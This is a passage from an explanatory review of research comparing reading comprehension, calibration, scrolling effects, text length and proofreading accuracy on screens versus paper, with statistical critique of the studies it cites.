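The other half of the students read two texts in a row, wrote four keywords for the first, predicted their score and took the test on it, then did the same for the second. Again there was no gap between screen and paper, but screen scores were no higher than in the group without keywords. Paper scores were lower, though not quite significantly (p = .07). Lauterman and Ackerman suggest that the delay before the test hurt everyone and that the keywords made up for it only on screen, where students had been reading less deeply. They call this explanation speculative,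 and testing it would require a group with the same delay but no keywords, which the experiment lacked.

Lauterman and Ackerman gave a fuller account in *Overcoming screen inferiority in learning and calibration* (2014). Delgado and colleagues report that its remedies helped only people who preferred to read on screen. If so, the remedies would do little for the many readers who prefer paper.

There is less direct evidence that people read faster or more carelessly on screen. In its review of earlier work, *Middle-schoolers' reading and lexical-semantic processing depth* (Froud, Levinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a timed comprehension test that children finished faster but less accurately on a computer than on paper, which fits the explanation well. However, in *Children's reading comprehension and metacomprehension on screen*, 38 fifth-graders understood short texts better on paper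 even though they spent the same time on the first reading. And in Ackerman and Goldsmith's self-paced experiment, screen readers marked up an average of 4.7 of the six texts, compared with 3.5 for paper readers. People who highlight and annotate may still be reading superficially, but they are hardly reading as casually as they would read a chat message.

### Do readers notice what they have missed?

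The shallow-reading explanation also requires that people fail to notice they have understood less. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, which is how closely readers' estimates of their own performance match their actual performance. If people reading on screens are worse calibrated, they have less reason to slow down or reread.

Ackerman and Lauterman found better calibration on paper under most conditions. In the Haifa experiment with a time limit, screen readers predicted 71.0% and paper readers 65.6%, but both scored about 61%, so screen readers overestimated their scores by about 10 points and paper readers by about 5. Ackerman and Goldsmith call this difference in overconfidence significant, but their reported F(1, 68) = 2.50 corresponds to p = .12. Their self-paced experiment is more persuasive. The two groups predicted similar scores, but paper readers scored nine points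 higher, as expected under the stopping model if both groups had the same target.

Readers' predictions of their scores in these experiments often barely change when their comprehension does. When Lauterman and Ackerman's screen readers improved with practice, their predictions stayed almost the same, so they became less overconfident only because their scores rose. Similarly, the fifth-graders' estimates of their own understanding did not reflect the advantage they had on paper. If people predict roughly the same score regardless of how well they do, anything that lowers their scores will make them look overconfident. Overconfidence on screen may therefore be a result of lower comprehension rather than its cause.

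Delgado and Salmerón found no difference in calibration between any of their groups, the one part of the 2012 pattern they did not replicate. The hurried screen readers understood less, so if they were as well calibrated as the others, their predictions must have been lower too. They may therefore have had some idea that they had understood less. With about 35 students per group, though, a moderate difference in calibration could have gone undetected.

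Evidence from adolescents is more favourable to the theory. Froud and colleagues describe work by Ronconi and colleagues in which overconfidence statistically accounted for some of the medium's effect on how well students grasped main ideas and key points. Boys were more overconfident than girls when reading on screen. Reading speed did not differ between the media overall, so if overconfidence harmed comprehension, it probably didn't do so by making students finish early.

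### Attention and distraction

Another possibility is that screen readers' attention lapses more often. Delgado and Salmerón measured mind-wandering directly in their experiment. Paper readers' minds wandered less under time pressure than with free time, while screen readers' minds wandered about as much in both conditions. With free time there was no difference between the media, so the screen readers failed to concentrate harder under time pressure rather than drifting off more in general.

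The attention and shallow-reading explanations for this result overlap. Readers who see no need for careful reading will let their minds wander, and mind-wandering makes reading superficial. Delgado and Salmerón take the result as support for shallow processing. They did not control how much people's minds wandered, so they cannot show that it caused the lower comprehension. Readers' minds may instead have wandered because they could not follow a difficult text.

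Outside distractions are easier to study because experimenters can switch them on and off. *Distractions in digital reading* (Shen, 2025) pooled 32 studies that compared distracted readers with undistracted ones and found an average effect of −0.64, about three times the usual gap between screen and paper. The distractions included instant messages, other reading material, television, background music and noise. Television and music were especially harmful.

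But Shen's figure measures the effect of distraction, not of reading on a screen. A television in the room would also disturb someone reading a printout. For distraction of this strength alone to produce a gap of 0.21, the share of readers it affected would have to be about 33 percentage points higher on screen than on paper. This is unlikely in a laboratory where nobody receives messages and an experimenter is watching. In an office, where messages arrive on the same display as the document, distraction could well widen the gap beyond what the experiments show. Closing the mail program would then be a simpler remedy than printing the report.

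Researchers can look for differences in attention by recording brain activity instead of asking readers. Zivan, Vaknin and colleagues (2023), in *Higher theta-beta ratio during screen-based vs. printed paper*, placed electrodes on the scalps of 15 children aged six to eight while they read one 100-word text on each medium. The team measured the ratio of slow theta waves to faster beta waves. Earlier researchers had linked a high ratio to mind-wandering and poor attention. The ratio was higher on screen than on paper, and it rose most in children who did worse on a separate attention test.

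However, the children did not understand less on screen. They answered 4.08 of five questions correctly on screen and 3.75 on paper, a difference well within chance, so there was no comprehension loss for the brain recordings to explain. The experimenters also switched the monitor off while the children read on paper, so the conditions differed in lighting as well as reading surface.

It is also unclear what the theta waves mean. Froud and colleagues describe an experiment by Kretzschmar and colleagues in which older adults had weaker theta activity when reading on a tablet than on paper. Kretzschmar's team linked theta to storing information in memory, and thought the tablet's backlight had made reading easier. So one team interprets more theta on a screen as a sign of poor attention, while another interprets less as a sign of easier reading.

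Studies of blood flow in the brain have a similar problem. In two that Froud and colleagues review, people performed equally well on paper and on screen but had less activity in the front of the brain when they read on paper. The researchers took this to mean that paper was more efficient. In a third, people who had written appointments in a paper notebook had more activity there when they later recalled them, which the researchers also took as a possible advantage for paper. Both interpretations may be right, because the studies involved different tasks and stages of memory. But if either more or less activity can count in favour of paper, the recordings need support from comprehension scores.

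Froud and colleagues reduced this freedom by predicting the pattern in advance. They had 59 children, mostly in fifth and sixth grade, read passages of about 190 words on both media. After each passage, the children judged whether single words were related to it while the team recorded the N400, a brain response that is stronger when a word doesn't fit the meaning of what came before. After screen reading, moderately related words produced much the same response as unrelated ones, as the team had predicted for shallow reading. After paper reading, the response to moderately related words was closer to the response to related ones. The prediction held only in part, because the team had expected three distinct levels of response on paper.

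This is better evidence of a difference in how deeply children process a text, but it doesn't show what causes the difference. The N400 was a response to words shown after the children had finished reading, so a child who had skimmed the passage and one who had daydreamed through half of it could both have found the moderately related words surprising.

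## Do scrolling and length widen the gap?

Scrolling may widen paper's advantage in comprehension a little, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. Text length made almost no difference in the pooled studies, though few of them probably used very long texts. Delgado and colleagues found an average gap of −0.25 in the 37 comparisons where people had to scroll on the screen and −0.13 in the 12 where they did not. The gap was −0.25 for texts under 1,000 words and −0.22 for longer ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

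### Why the scrolling result is inconclusive

The paper advantage was significant in the comparisons with scrolling (confidence interval −0.33 to −0.16) and just short of significant in those without it (−0.27 to 0.01). This difference does not establish that scrolling causes the gap. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and the second includes zero partly because it comes from a third as many comparisons. If the true gap were 0.21 with or without scrolling, a set of 12 comparisons as imprecise as these would miss significance about one time in six.

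As with device type, the test that counts is of the difference itself. Using the standard errors implied by the two intervals,

$$z=\frac{-0.25-(-0.13)}{\sqrt{0.043^2+0.071^2}}\approx-1.4$$

If scrolling had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly 15% of the time. Given the margin of error, scrolling could widen the gap by as much as 0.28 or narrow it by as much as 0.04. The same caution applies to the 2026 network meta-analysis. Its gaps for unscrolled text were only 0.03 to 0.12, but unless the gaps for scrolled text are reliably larger, this isn't evidence that scrolling widens the gap.

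Even a significant difference would not show that scrolling was the cause, because computers usually scroll text, while tablets and e-readers often display it in pages. In the same dataset, the difference between computers and handheld devices (−0.23 against −0.12) is almost the same size as the difference between scrolled and unscrolled text. The two results may largely come from the same studies, in which case the averages can't show whether the device or the scrolling mattered.

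Delgado and colleagues mention two studies in their dataset that compared scrolled with unscrolled text directly, by Pommerich (2004) and by Higgins and colleagues (2005). In both, people scored higher without scrolling, but the difference was not significant. This is expected if the effect is small, because reliably detecting a true difference of 0.12 would take nearly 1,100 readers for each version of the text.

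### What "over 1,000 words" covers

The length comparison has a smaller margin of error. The gap for texts over 1,000 words could be up to 0.11 wider than for shorter texts or up to 0.17 narrower, so exceeding that length is unlikely to change the gap much.

However, 1,000 words is a low threshold. The expository texts that Ackerman and Lauterman used, at 1,000 to 1,200 words, would count as long. A 1,000-word text takes about five minutes to read, while a 10,000-word document takes most of an hour. If fatigue or wandering attention affects people more on a screen, the effect may not begin within 1,200 words, in which case an average dominated by texts of that length would not show it.

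The meta-analysis had hardly any longer texts to include. Five months after it came out, Mangen, Olivier and Velay (2019) published *Comparing Comprehension of a Long Text Read in Print Book*, which tested people on a story of about 10,800 words. They described their experiment as the first to compare a long, linear text on paper and screen. The pooled result therefore provides very little evidence about documents that might take an editor or analyst an afternoon.

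### Remembering where something stood

The usual explanation for a scrolling effect is that people remember where on a page they read something. A reader who has forgotten a formula may still know that it was near the top of a right-hand page, and can use that memory to find it again. Scrolling changes where text appears on the display, so remembering a sentence's position there doesn't help the reader find it. Hou, Wu and Harrell (2017), in *Reading on Paper and Screen among Senior Adults*, call the reader's mental picture of the layout a cognitive map.

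A poor mental map of a text would make passages harder to find, but the reason it would also harm comprehension is less obvious. Sanchez and Wiley (2009), in *To Scroll or Not To Scroll*, suggest that readers who lack fixed positions spend effort keeping track of the text, which leaves less for understanding it. If so, readers with little capacity to spare should suffer most.

Sanchez and Wiley also considered whether scrolling might help readers form a single connected picture of the text, instead of many small ones, by keeping it all on one continuous page. They cite earlier work in which scrolling seemed to make skimming and visual search more efficient. Headings still serve as landmarks in scrolled text, and a scroll bar shows roughly how far down a passage was.

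If the explanation is right, the fixed layout matters, not the paper. Readers should then do about as well with a screen that turns pages as with a book, and as badly with paper they have to scroll as with a scrolling screen. In a recent student thesis, Vermeulen notes that a few studies suggest only minimal differences for adults when the screen copies the fixed format of a page.

### Experiments that vary scrolling

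Piolat, Roussey and Thunin (1997) gave people a short expository text, in pages or as scrolling text. According to Sanchez and Wiley, those who read it in pages were better at finding information again and remembered more details. Their summaries were also somewhat better, but not significantly so. Sanchez and Wiley doubt that the summaries measured comprehension well, because someone who remembers a good topic sentence can write a good summary without understanding how the ideas fit together.

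The result for finding information is more relevant to checking a document, because a reader who suspects that a passage conflicts with another has to find the other passage to check. However, it is not evidence about error detection, because readers who can find a passage when asked may never suspect that it contradicts something else.

Sanchez and Wiley used a stricter test of understanding. They gave 40 students 15 minutes to read an illustrated text of about 2,700 words on the causes of ice ages. Half read it as one long scrolling page and half as 13 shorter pages with links to move forward and back. Without the text, the students then wrote an essay on what causes ice ages, which two coders checked for five key ideas. Those who scrolled included 1.40 of the ideas on average, and those who used the shorter pages included 2.50. The difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, ten times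 the difference between scrolled and unscrolled text in the meta-analysis.

The loss was concentrated among people with less working-memory capacity, which is the ability to hold some information in mind while processing other information. Sanchez and Wiley measured it by having students judge simple sums while remembering a growing list of letters. Students with higher scores wrote better essays in the scrolling group (β = .54), but the score made no difference in the other group (β = −.12). This fits the idea that scrolling takes mental effort, although 20 students per group is a small sample for comparing two correlations.

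A repeat with a different text gave a much smaller difference. 37 students had 17 minutes for about 3,500 words on the Irish potato famine, and the coders looked for eight ideas. They found an average of 3.33 with scrolling and 3.58 without, a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Sanchez and Wiley conclude from the two experiments together that scrolling reduces understanding, especially for readers with lower capacity, but the averages alone support this only for the ice-age text.

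Running out of time might explain part of the ice-age result. The text's first idea appeared in 9 essays by students who had scrolled and 8 by students who hadn't, while the last idea appeared in only 1 essay from the scrolling group and 8 from the other. Reading 2,700 words at an ordinary pace takes nearly the full 15 minutes, so students who lost their place while scrolling may not have reached the end. But the pattern across the five ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. Students in the famine experiment also had even less time per word, yet the last idea in that text was about equally rare in both groups.

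A more serious problem is that the two versions differed in more than scrolling. Sanchez and Wiley split the paged version at its subheadings, so students reading it saw one topic at a time and had to click to start the next. That may have encouraged them to stop and think about each topic. An ordinary PDF breaks wherever the page is full, often mid-sentence, and might not give the same benefit. The experiments also had no paper group, so they can show how scrolling affects people reading on a screen, but not whether a paged screen matches paper.

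Hou, Rashid and Lee (2017), in *Cognitive map or medium materiality*, divided 45 people between a paper book, a digital version that matched it and a digital version with a disrupted view of the text. The results largely supported their predictions based on the cognitive map and gave less support to those based on the physical feel of paper, as one would expect if layout matters more than the medium. But if the groups were equal in size, each had only 15 people, and a comparison between two groups that small will miss a gap of three-quarters of a standard deviation about half the time. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a disrupted view does harm than that a well-designed screen is as good as paper.

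### A scroll made of paper

Hou, Wu and Harrell tested the effect of scrolling separately from that of screens. Their 81 participants, aged 57 to 85, read on an iPad or on paper, and about half of each group turned pages while the rest scrolled. The researchers made a paper scroll for those scrolling on paper, who rolled it upward as they read. Everyone read a story and a science article of more than 3,000 words each, at their own pace, and answered 20 questions in all. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

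| | Paper | iPad |
|---|---|---|
| Turning pages | 16.10 | 15.00 |
| Scrolling | 15.70 | 16.10 |

Neither scrolling nor the medium had a significant effect. People who scrolled averaged 15.90 and people who turned pages 15.55, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in favour of scrolling. Given the margin of error, scrolling is unlikely to have lowered these readers' scores by more than about 0.3 standard deviations. That is consistent with the loss of 0.12 in the meta-analysis, but not with a loss close to that in the ice-age experiment.

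The averages don't follow the predicted pattern. When people turned pages, the layouts were identical and the gap should have vanished, but paper was ahead by 1.1 answers. When they scrolled, paper was behind by 0.4. With about 20 people in each group, a reversal of this size would occur by chance roughly one time in five, so it isn't evidence that scrolling helps on a screen.

Hou, Wu and Harrell suggest that their participants, who were well educated, had plenty of time and knew that questions were coming, read carefully enough to make up for a poor mental map of the text. They recommend trying a time limit. Sanchez and Wiley set one, which could explain why readers did worse in their ice-age study but not in this one. This explanation would also fit the finding that time limits widen the gap between paper and screen, but nobody has yet varied scrolling and time pressure in the same experiment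 under all these conditions.

Scrolling did make people more tired, by a small but statistically significant amount (p = .01). The published averages imply that just one of the 40 people who turned pages reported any fatigue, compared with at most nine of the 41 who scrolled. Fatigue was no lower with the paper scroll than with the scrolling iPad, so the screen itself doesn't seem to have been the cause. But hardly anyone is used to reading from a paper scroll, and the unfamiliarity could itself be tiring.

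### An hour with one story

Mangen and colleagues studied length without scrolling. Fifty young adults read the same 28-page mystery story, half in a printed pocket book and half on a Kindle that turned pages at the press of a button. The pages looked identical because both versions came from one PDF file. The printed story was inside a 250-page dummy book so that it would feel like a real book. People read at their own pace and took just under an hour on either medium.

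On most measures the groups did about equally well. They recognised similar numbers of words and sentences from the story, reported similar engagement with it and answered similar shares of the factual questions correctly, 63.5% in print and 60.5% on the Kindle. The differences appeared when people had to place events in time or in the text:

- On questions about when things happened and how long they lasted, print readers got 57% right and Kindle readers 44%.
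- When people had to arrange 14 events in the order of the plot, print readers put an average of 4.8 pairs of events the wrong way round and Kindle readers 7.8, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations.
- When people had to say whether an event came in the first, middle or last third of the text, print readers did better on events from the first third, but not significantly better overall.

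The plot difference is smaller than it sounds, because even the Kindle readers had more than 90% of the 91 possible pairs of events in the right order. All three differences were only just significant, and they came from about ten comparisons. They still deserve more trust than three scattered results would, since Mangen and colleagues had predicted trouble with time and place in particular. The result for the first third is the weakest, because the print advantage there was not significantly larger than in the rest of the story.

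Mangen and colleagues think the explanation is tactile. As someone reads a book, the pages on the left grow heavier and those on the right grow lighter, so the reader can feel how far they have got. A Kindle doesn't provide this cue. People who were better at locating events in the text were also better at putting plot events in order (r = −0.36 between locating accuracy and the number of misplaced pairs), which is consistent with a sense of place supporting a sense of time. But a good memory for the story would help with both tasks, so the correlation can't separate the two explanations.

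This is hard to reconcile with Hou, Rashid and Lee's finding that the feel of paper mattered little. Mangen and colleagues regard layout and touch as two aspects of the same thing, and think touch helps only when a text is long enough for its thickness to be informative. The idea is plausible, but in an earlier experiment by Mangen and Kuiken, even with a text of about 2,700 words, people who read on paper reported a better sense of their place in it than people who read on an iPad, though they did no better on the cognitive measures.

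The laboratory conditions may have exaggerated the difference. Mangen and colleagues removed the page numbers from both versions and hid the Kindle's progress bar, so touch was the main clue to a reader's position. Kindle readers can ordinarily see the progress bar, and readers of a long report can usually see page numbers. Most participants were also new to the Kindle. Mangen and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the study largely exploratory.

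On length, the experiment mainly shows that an hour of reading on a screen does not produce a dramatic loss. With 25 people per group, it had only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting a general gap of 0.21. It also used a story, the kind of text for which Delgado and colleagues found no gap, and had no short version for comparison. So it can't settle whether a report of the same length would show a larger gap than a short article.

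### Moving between distant passages

Length might widen the gap by itself if an hour at a screen is more tiring or distracting than an hour with a printout. In that case, someone who reads a long report straight through is at a disadvantage on a screen. But length might matter only because it makes readers move back and forth in the document. Then the person reading straight through may be fine, while someone who checks page 31 against page 3 is still at a disadvantage.

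Readers need this kind of movement to find contradictions in long documents. In the invented passage about the reservoir, the original capacity of 40 million litres and the "doubled" capacity of 60 million were in neighbouring sentences. If they were thirty pages apart, a reader would have to suspect that the figures don't match, remember roughly where the earlier one was, go back to it while keeping the later one in mind, and then return. On paper, the reader can mark the place with a finger or lay the two sheets side by side.

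Hirohito Shibata and Kengo Omura have studied such movements in a series of experiments. In *Comparison between paper and electronic media in reading documents* (2011), they had 18 people read aloud from documents with endnotes, which meant repeatedly turning to the back and returning. Participants were 6.8% faster on paper than on a large display and 11.4% faster than on a small one. Reading aloud makes it hard to skim, so most of the difference probably came from moving between pages. Participants recognised the content equally well afterwards, regardless of the medium.

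The difference was larger when people had to compare documents. In *Effects of paper in moving and arranging documents* (Shibata and Omura, 2010), 24 people proofread texts while consulting other documents, on paper and on a PC with a 27-inch display. They took 23.2% less time on paper, and their error detection rate was 11.5% higher, which could mean either a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

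This result is the most relevant here for anyone who checks long documents, because it measures error detection directly in a task that required cross-checking. People were both faster and more accurate on paper, which is unusual. More careful work alone would not explain this, because it should have taken longer. Shibata and Omura attribute the difference to how easily people can move and arrange sheets of paper, which fits the gain in speed particularly well. But people can also touch and point at words on paper, which Shibata examined separately in a 2015 experiment.

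The result does not yet show that cross-checking widens the gap between paper and screen. To show that, the same people would also have to proofread similar texts whose errors were all visible without looking anything up, and the gap would have to be smaller for those texts. Several documents are also not quite the same as one long document. Separate sheets are easier to spread across a desk than a bound report, and a reader on a PC can open the same file in two windows. An experiment could settle both claims by planting contradictions in neighbouring paragraphs and thirty pages apart, in short and long documents, on paper and on screen.

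Screens aren't always worse than paper when people have to jump around in a text. Shibata and Omura's *Comparing Paper Books and Electronic Media* describes another experiment, in which people looked up answers in manuals and searched collections for photographs. They were fastest with a paper book or a PC and had trouble flipping through pages on an e-reader. The PC was better than the book for moving quickly through consecutive pages, while the book let people start from the middle or the end. This result doesn't support a claim as broad as the title of the two researchers' 2020 book, *Why Digital Displays Cannot Replace Paper*.

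The poor results for e-readers also complicate the choice of device for long reports. A large monitor may be better than a tablet or e-reader for someone who has to compare distant passages, even though the average comprehension gap was smaller on handheld devices than on computers. That difference was not significant.

A search command can make a computer quicker than paper, but only for readers who know what to look for. If a document gives the reservoir's volume as 40 million litres on page 3 and 60 million on page 31, a reader who searches for "60 million" will not find the earlier figure. Searching for "litres" would find it, perhaps among dozens of others. Either search helps only if the reader already suspects an error.

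## Did proofreaders miss more errors on early computer screens?

Proofreaders probably missed more errors on early screens, but not many more. Vitello tabulates 18 experiments from 1983 to 1998 that measured proofreading accuracy on paper and on a screen. In six of them, people missed significantly more errors on the screen in at least one comparison with normal print. They did not miss significantly fewer on the screen in any experiment, except when the experimenters had deliberately distorted the print. If the medium made no difference, a single comparison would show significantly more missed errors on the screen about one time in forty. Six out of 18 would therefore be unlikely by chance, even though some experiments included several comparisons. In the experiments with the most planted errors, people missed 2 to 9 percentage points more on the screen.

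These results are dated. Nearly all the screens were cathode-ray tubes (CRTs), the bulky glass displays that came before flat panels, and many showed green or white letters on a dark background. Some of the earliest participants had hardly used a computer. But the early studies are still the main evidence on long sessions, because they had people proofread for up to 50 minutes at a stretch, compared with a few minutes per text in experiments after 2000.

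### Marking errors on the screen or beside it

Wright and Lickorish (1983) ran the earliest of these experiments. They recruited 32 people with an average age of 45 from a psychology research panel and had each proofread four published articles of about 1,500 words. Each article contained 39 planted errors, of which 25 were simple spelling and typing mistakes and 14 were what Vitello calls text manipulation errors. Working at their own pace, everyone read two articles on paper and two on a 12-inch Apple II monitor with white letters on black. When reading on the monitor, half the people recorded the errors on the screen and half on a separate sheet of paper.

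Those who used the separate sheet missed an average of 8.13 errors per article on screen and 7.19 on paper, a significant difference. Those who recorded errors on the screen missed 7.54 on screen and 6.75 on paper, which was not a significant difference. These averages hardly support Vitello's claim that the recording method changed the effect of the medium on accuracy. The gap between screen and paper was 0.94 errors in the first group and 0.79 in the second, about 2% of the planted errors in both. A difference of 0.15 errors between two groups of 16 people is negligible. As with scrolling, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other do not show that the two effects differ.

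The method of recording errors affected speed at first. On the first article, people who recorded errors on the screen took 5.0 minutes longer than they did on paper, while people who used a separate sheet took 3.2 minutes longer. On the second article, both groups took 2.9 minutes longer, apparently because one article was enough to learn the procedure. The remaining slowdown of about 30% was unrelated to how people recorded errors. People were slower on screen and still missed slightly more errors, so they were not trading speed for accuracy.

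In other early experiments, the methods of recording errors differed more between paper and screen. Creed, Dennis and Newstead (1987) had students mark errors by hand on paper and with a joystick on screen. In Gould and Grischkowsky's (1984) experiment at IBM, people circled errors on paper and pointed to them on screen. The accuracy measures that Vitello lists for these experiments leave out false alarms, so accuracy could have been lower on screen partly because people were less willing to report errors there.

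### Do misses build up over a long session?

Wilkinson and Robinshaw (1987) found that they do, but only on a screen. Their 24 readers, aged 22 to 65, proofread a text about the countryside for 50 minutes and called out the errors. The screen showed light green letters on darker green. The table gives approximate figures that Vitello read off the published graphs.

| Ten-minute period | Missed on paper | Missed on screen | Lines read on paper | Lines read on screen |
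|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22% | 25% | 145 | 110 |
| Second | 25% | 33% | 150 | 115 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 150 | 115 |
| Fourth | 22% | 30% | 150 | 115 |
| Fifth | 25% | 38% | 150 | 125 |

The effect of the medium changed significantly over the session. On screen, people missed more errors in the second period than in the first, then slightly fewer, then many more in the last. They also read faster in the last period, so they may have been hurrying to finish as well as getting tired. The text had about one error in every seven or eight lines, so the change from the first period to the last amounts to two or three more missed errors per reader.

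Gould and Grischkowsky tested people for much longer and found no such decline. Their 24 clerk-typists proofread for 45 minutes in each of six hourly periods. They missed 30% of the misspellings on paper and 33% on screen, a difference that was not significant and did not grow significantly during the day. The miss rate stayed near 30% on paper and moved between about 30% and 35% on screen without climbing steadily. Measures of comfort, vision and body movement did not differ between paper and screen.

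Breaks could explain only part of the difference between the two results. If the typists rested for the remaining 15 minutes of each hour, they may have tired during each session and recovered before the next, which would not show in the hourly averages. But if they had tired as Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers did, their overall gap between screen and paper would still have been larger than 3 percentage points. Wilkinson and Robinshaw's readers missed about 31% of errors on screen and 24% on paper across the whole 50 minutes, a gap of 7 points.

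The errors also differed. Wilkinson and Robinshaw planted missing and extra spaces and wrong capitals as well as misspellings, and a green-on-green display may have made a stray space particularly hard to see. Only five of their readers had any proofreading experience, whereas clerk-typists handle text for a living. Nobody has separated these explanations. The typists provide more evidence, since at their reading speeds each of them would have come across about 48 errors an hour on screen and 61 on paper. The loss of accuracy on early screens is therefore more likely to have been small and fairly constant than to have grown over several hours, though people who worked without a break may be an exception.

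### Which errors did people miss?

Poor screens should mainly hide errors that depend on small visual details. Creed and colleagues tested this using texts with 18 errors each. Some errors replaced a letter with a similar-looking one (such as "c" for "e"), some replaced a letter with one that looked quite different, and the rest were syntactic. If the three types were equally common, the highest possible score for each was six.

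In the first experiment, students read from printed paper, a photograph of the screen or the screen itself. They found an average of 4.8 errors of each type in print, 4.5 in the photograph and 4.3 on screen, and only the difference between print and screen was significant. As expected, scores fell more for wrong letters that resembled the right one (4.8 in print, 4.0 in the photograph and 3.8 on screen) than for dissimilar letters (5.1, 5.0 and 4.9). However, the effect of the medium did not differ significantly between types of error.

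In the second experiment, averaged over two page layouts, students found 0.6 fewer similar-letter errors, 0.1 fewer dissimilar-letter errors and 0.9 fewer syntactic errors on screen than on paper. A visual explanation would not predict the largest loss for syntactic errors, because people can read every word clearly and still miss them. Poorly displayed letters might make these errors harder to notice by taking up attention that readers need for the sentence. But the loss for syntactic errors was only 0.2 in the first experiment, so the larger loss in the second may be partly due to chance.

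Two other studies found no effect of the medium. In *Analysis of errors located by business students in hardcopy versus softcopy documents* (Seibel, 1988), 61 high-school students proofread the same letter, report and memo on paper and on screen. They found the same number of errors in both media, and the medium was unrelated to the type of error they found. Reusing the documents probably made any difference harder to detect, because a student who has found an error on paper may remember it on screen. The study is a master's thesis, so it falls outside Vitello's review of journal articles.

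The other study, by Gujar, Harrison and Fishkin (1998), planted rhyming words as errors instead of misspellings. It compared two screens, one almost as sharp as laser print, with four versions of a paper page. Some of the paper versions sat inside the casing of a screen or under glass, which removed the feel of loose paper. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the six displays. But with ten readers per display and 20 errors in a text, the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of several percentage points.

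### IBM's search for a cause

In *Reading from paper versus reading from screens*, Dillon, McKnight and Richardson (1988) reviewed claims that reading from screens was slower, less accurate, more tiring and less pleasant, and that it reduced comprehension. Slowness was the best established of these problems, and an IBM group led by John Gould spent three years looking for its cause.

In ten experiments published in 1987, the group first changed one feature at a time. Paper usually lies flat while a monitor stands upright, so the researchers put the paper in an upright holder. People read 216 words per minute from paper in either position and 185 from the screen. Changing the shape of the page also made little difference. A gas-panel display, which showed red letters and had no cathode-ray tube, was about as slow as the CRTs. In one experiment, half the readers used CRTs every day and half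 had never used one. *Why reading was slower from CRT displays than from paper* (Gould, Alfaro and colleagues, 1987) concluded that neither age, nor experience, nor an inherent defect of the CRT could explain the difference.

No single feature did. The group then looked for a screen that people could read as fast as paper, and reported six more experiments later the same year. The screens in these experiments showed dark letters on a light background, with fonts like those in print and higher resolution. Some also had anti-aliasing, which shades the edges of letters grey so that curves and diagonals look smooth instead of stepped. The table shows some of the group's comparisons between a screen and normal print, from results Vitello collected.

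| Screen | Words per minute, paper | Words per minute, screen | Errors detected, paper | Errors detected, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green on dark, six hourly periods | 205 | 159 | 70% | 67% |
| Green on dark, photograph experiment | 222 | 165 | 85% | 69% |
| Red on dark, gas panel | 200 | 170 | 84% | 89% |
| Dark on light, same fonts and layout as paper | 220 | 209 | 69% | 70% |
| Dark on light, higher resolution | 201 | 196 | 78% | 73% |
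| Dark on light, stepped letters | 262 | 240 | 77% | 65% |
| Dark on light, smoothed letters | 262 | 252 | 77% | 73% |
| Dark on light, smoothed letters, later experiment | 236 | 218 | 69% | 72% |

People read 15% to 26% more slowly than on paper when the screen showed green or red letters on a dark background, and 2% to 8% more slowly when it showed dark letters on a light background. In a direct comparison on one type of screen, people read 254 words per minute with dark letters on light and 236 with light letters on dark. In another experiment, smoothing the letters raised the speed from 240 to 252 words per minute. Gould and colleagues concluded that image quality caused the slower reading. They thought that fonts, resolution, smoothing and whether the letters were darker or lighter than the background each probably contributed, but they could not say how much.

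These results suggest that people read nearly as fast on the best screens as on paper, but not necessarily as fast. Readers were 4% slower on screens with smoothed letters than on paper in one experiment and 8% slower in the other. Neither difference was significant, but the experiments had only 15 and 18 readers, and a 5% difference was significant in another of the group's experiments.

Other researchers reached a similar view of reading speed. In *Image Quality Determines Differences in Reading Performance and Perceived Image Quality*, Jorna varied the quality of text on a CRT and in photographs. People read faster with better images in both media, and equally fast when the image quality was equal. In Muter and Maurutto (1991), *Reading and skimming from computer screens and books*, people read stories at 199 words per minute on a colour monitor and 211 in a book, not a significant difference,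 and understood them about equally well. The monitor did not smooth its text, so smoothing cannot be essential, although double spacing and bold letters may have compensated. When asked to skim, however, all 12 people were slower on the screen, averaging 501 words per minute compared with 851 in the book. They also understood more on the screen, so the difference may partly reflect a choice to skim less hastily.

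### Why image quality explains speed better than accuracy

In the IBM results, the speed gap shrinks as the screens improve, but the accuracy gap shows no such pattern. People found more errors on the gas panel than on paper, and fewer on some of the later, better screens.

The photograph experiment separates speed and accuracy most clearly. Nine people proofread from normal print, a colour photograph of the screen and the screen itself. The photograph reproduced the screen's letters and colours on paper. People read it at 176 words per minute, compared with 222 for print and 165 for the screen. They found 82% of the errors in it, compared with 85% for print and 69% for the screen. The look of the letters therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the loss in speed but only about a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

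That contrast is striking, but it comes from nine readers who each had only about 11 to 15 errors to find on each display. The result was different in Creed and colleagues' first experiment, where about three-fifths of the loss in accuracy was already present on the photograph. Results from such small samples are unstable. In another IBM experiment, ten people using the same model of screen found 90% of the errors on it and 76% to 79% on four versions of paper. This apparent advantage for the screen was almost as large as the disadvantage in the photograph experiment, but it was not significant.

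Detection rates are simply much harder to measure than speed. Every word contributes to a reading speed, while only the planted errors contribute to a detection rate. In the experiment on smoothing, 15 people read one text on each display, with six to nine errors in it. Even if every reader were equally skilled and every error equally hard to find, with a detection rate of 75%, the margin of error on the difference between two displays would be about

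$$1.96\sqrt{2\times\frac{0.75\times0.25}{15\times7.5}}\approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. The 12-point loss with stepped letters could be real, and so could the 4-point loss with smoothed ones, but an experiment of this size can't establish either. Vitello argues that the IBM group's methods were not insensitive in general, because they regularly detected differences in speed. This is true of speed, but it does not follow that they could have detected a modest difference in accuracy.

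Readers may also have stayed accurate by slowing down. When letters are hard to make out, people can spend longer on each line and still catch most of the errors. They could not do this if they had to finish the text by a deadline. The early experiments do not test that situation, because most of those with a time limit did not require people to reach the end of the text.

Very poor image quality reduces both reading speed and accuracy. The IBM group's last experiment included a poor-quality printout with distorted letters. People found only 42% of the errors on it, compared with 69% on good print and 63% to 72% on three screens, and they read it more slowly than text on any of the screens. Paper therefore gives no advantage in finding errors if the print is hard to read. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three screens, although people read fastest on the one with the best image.

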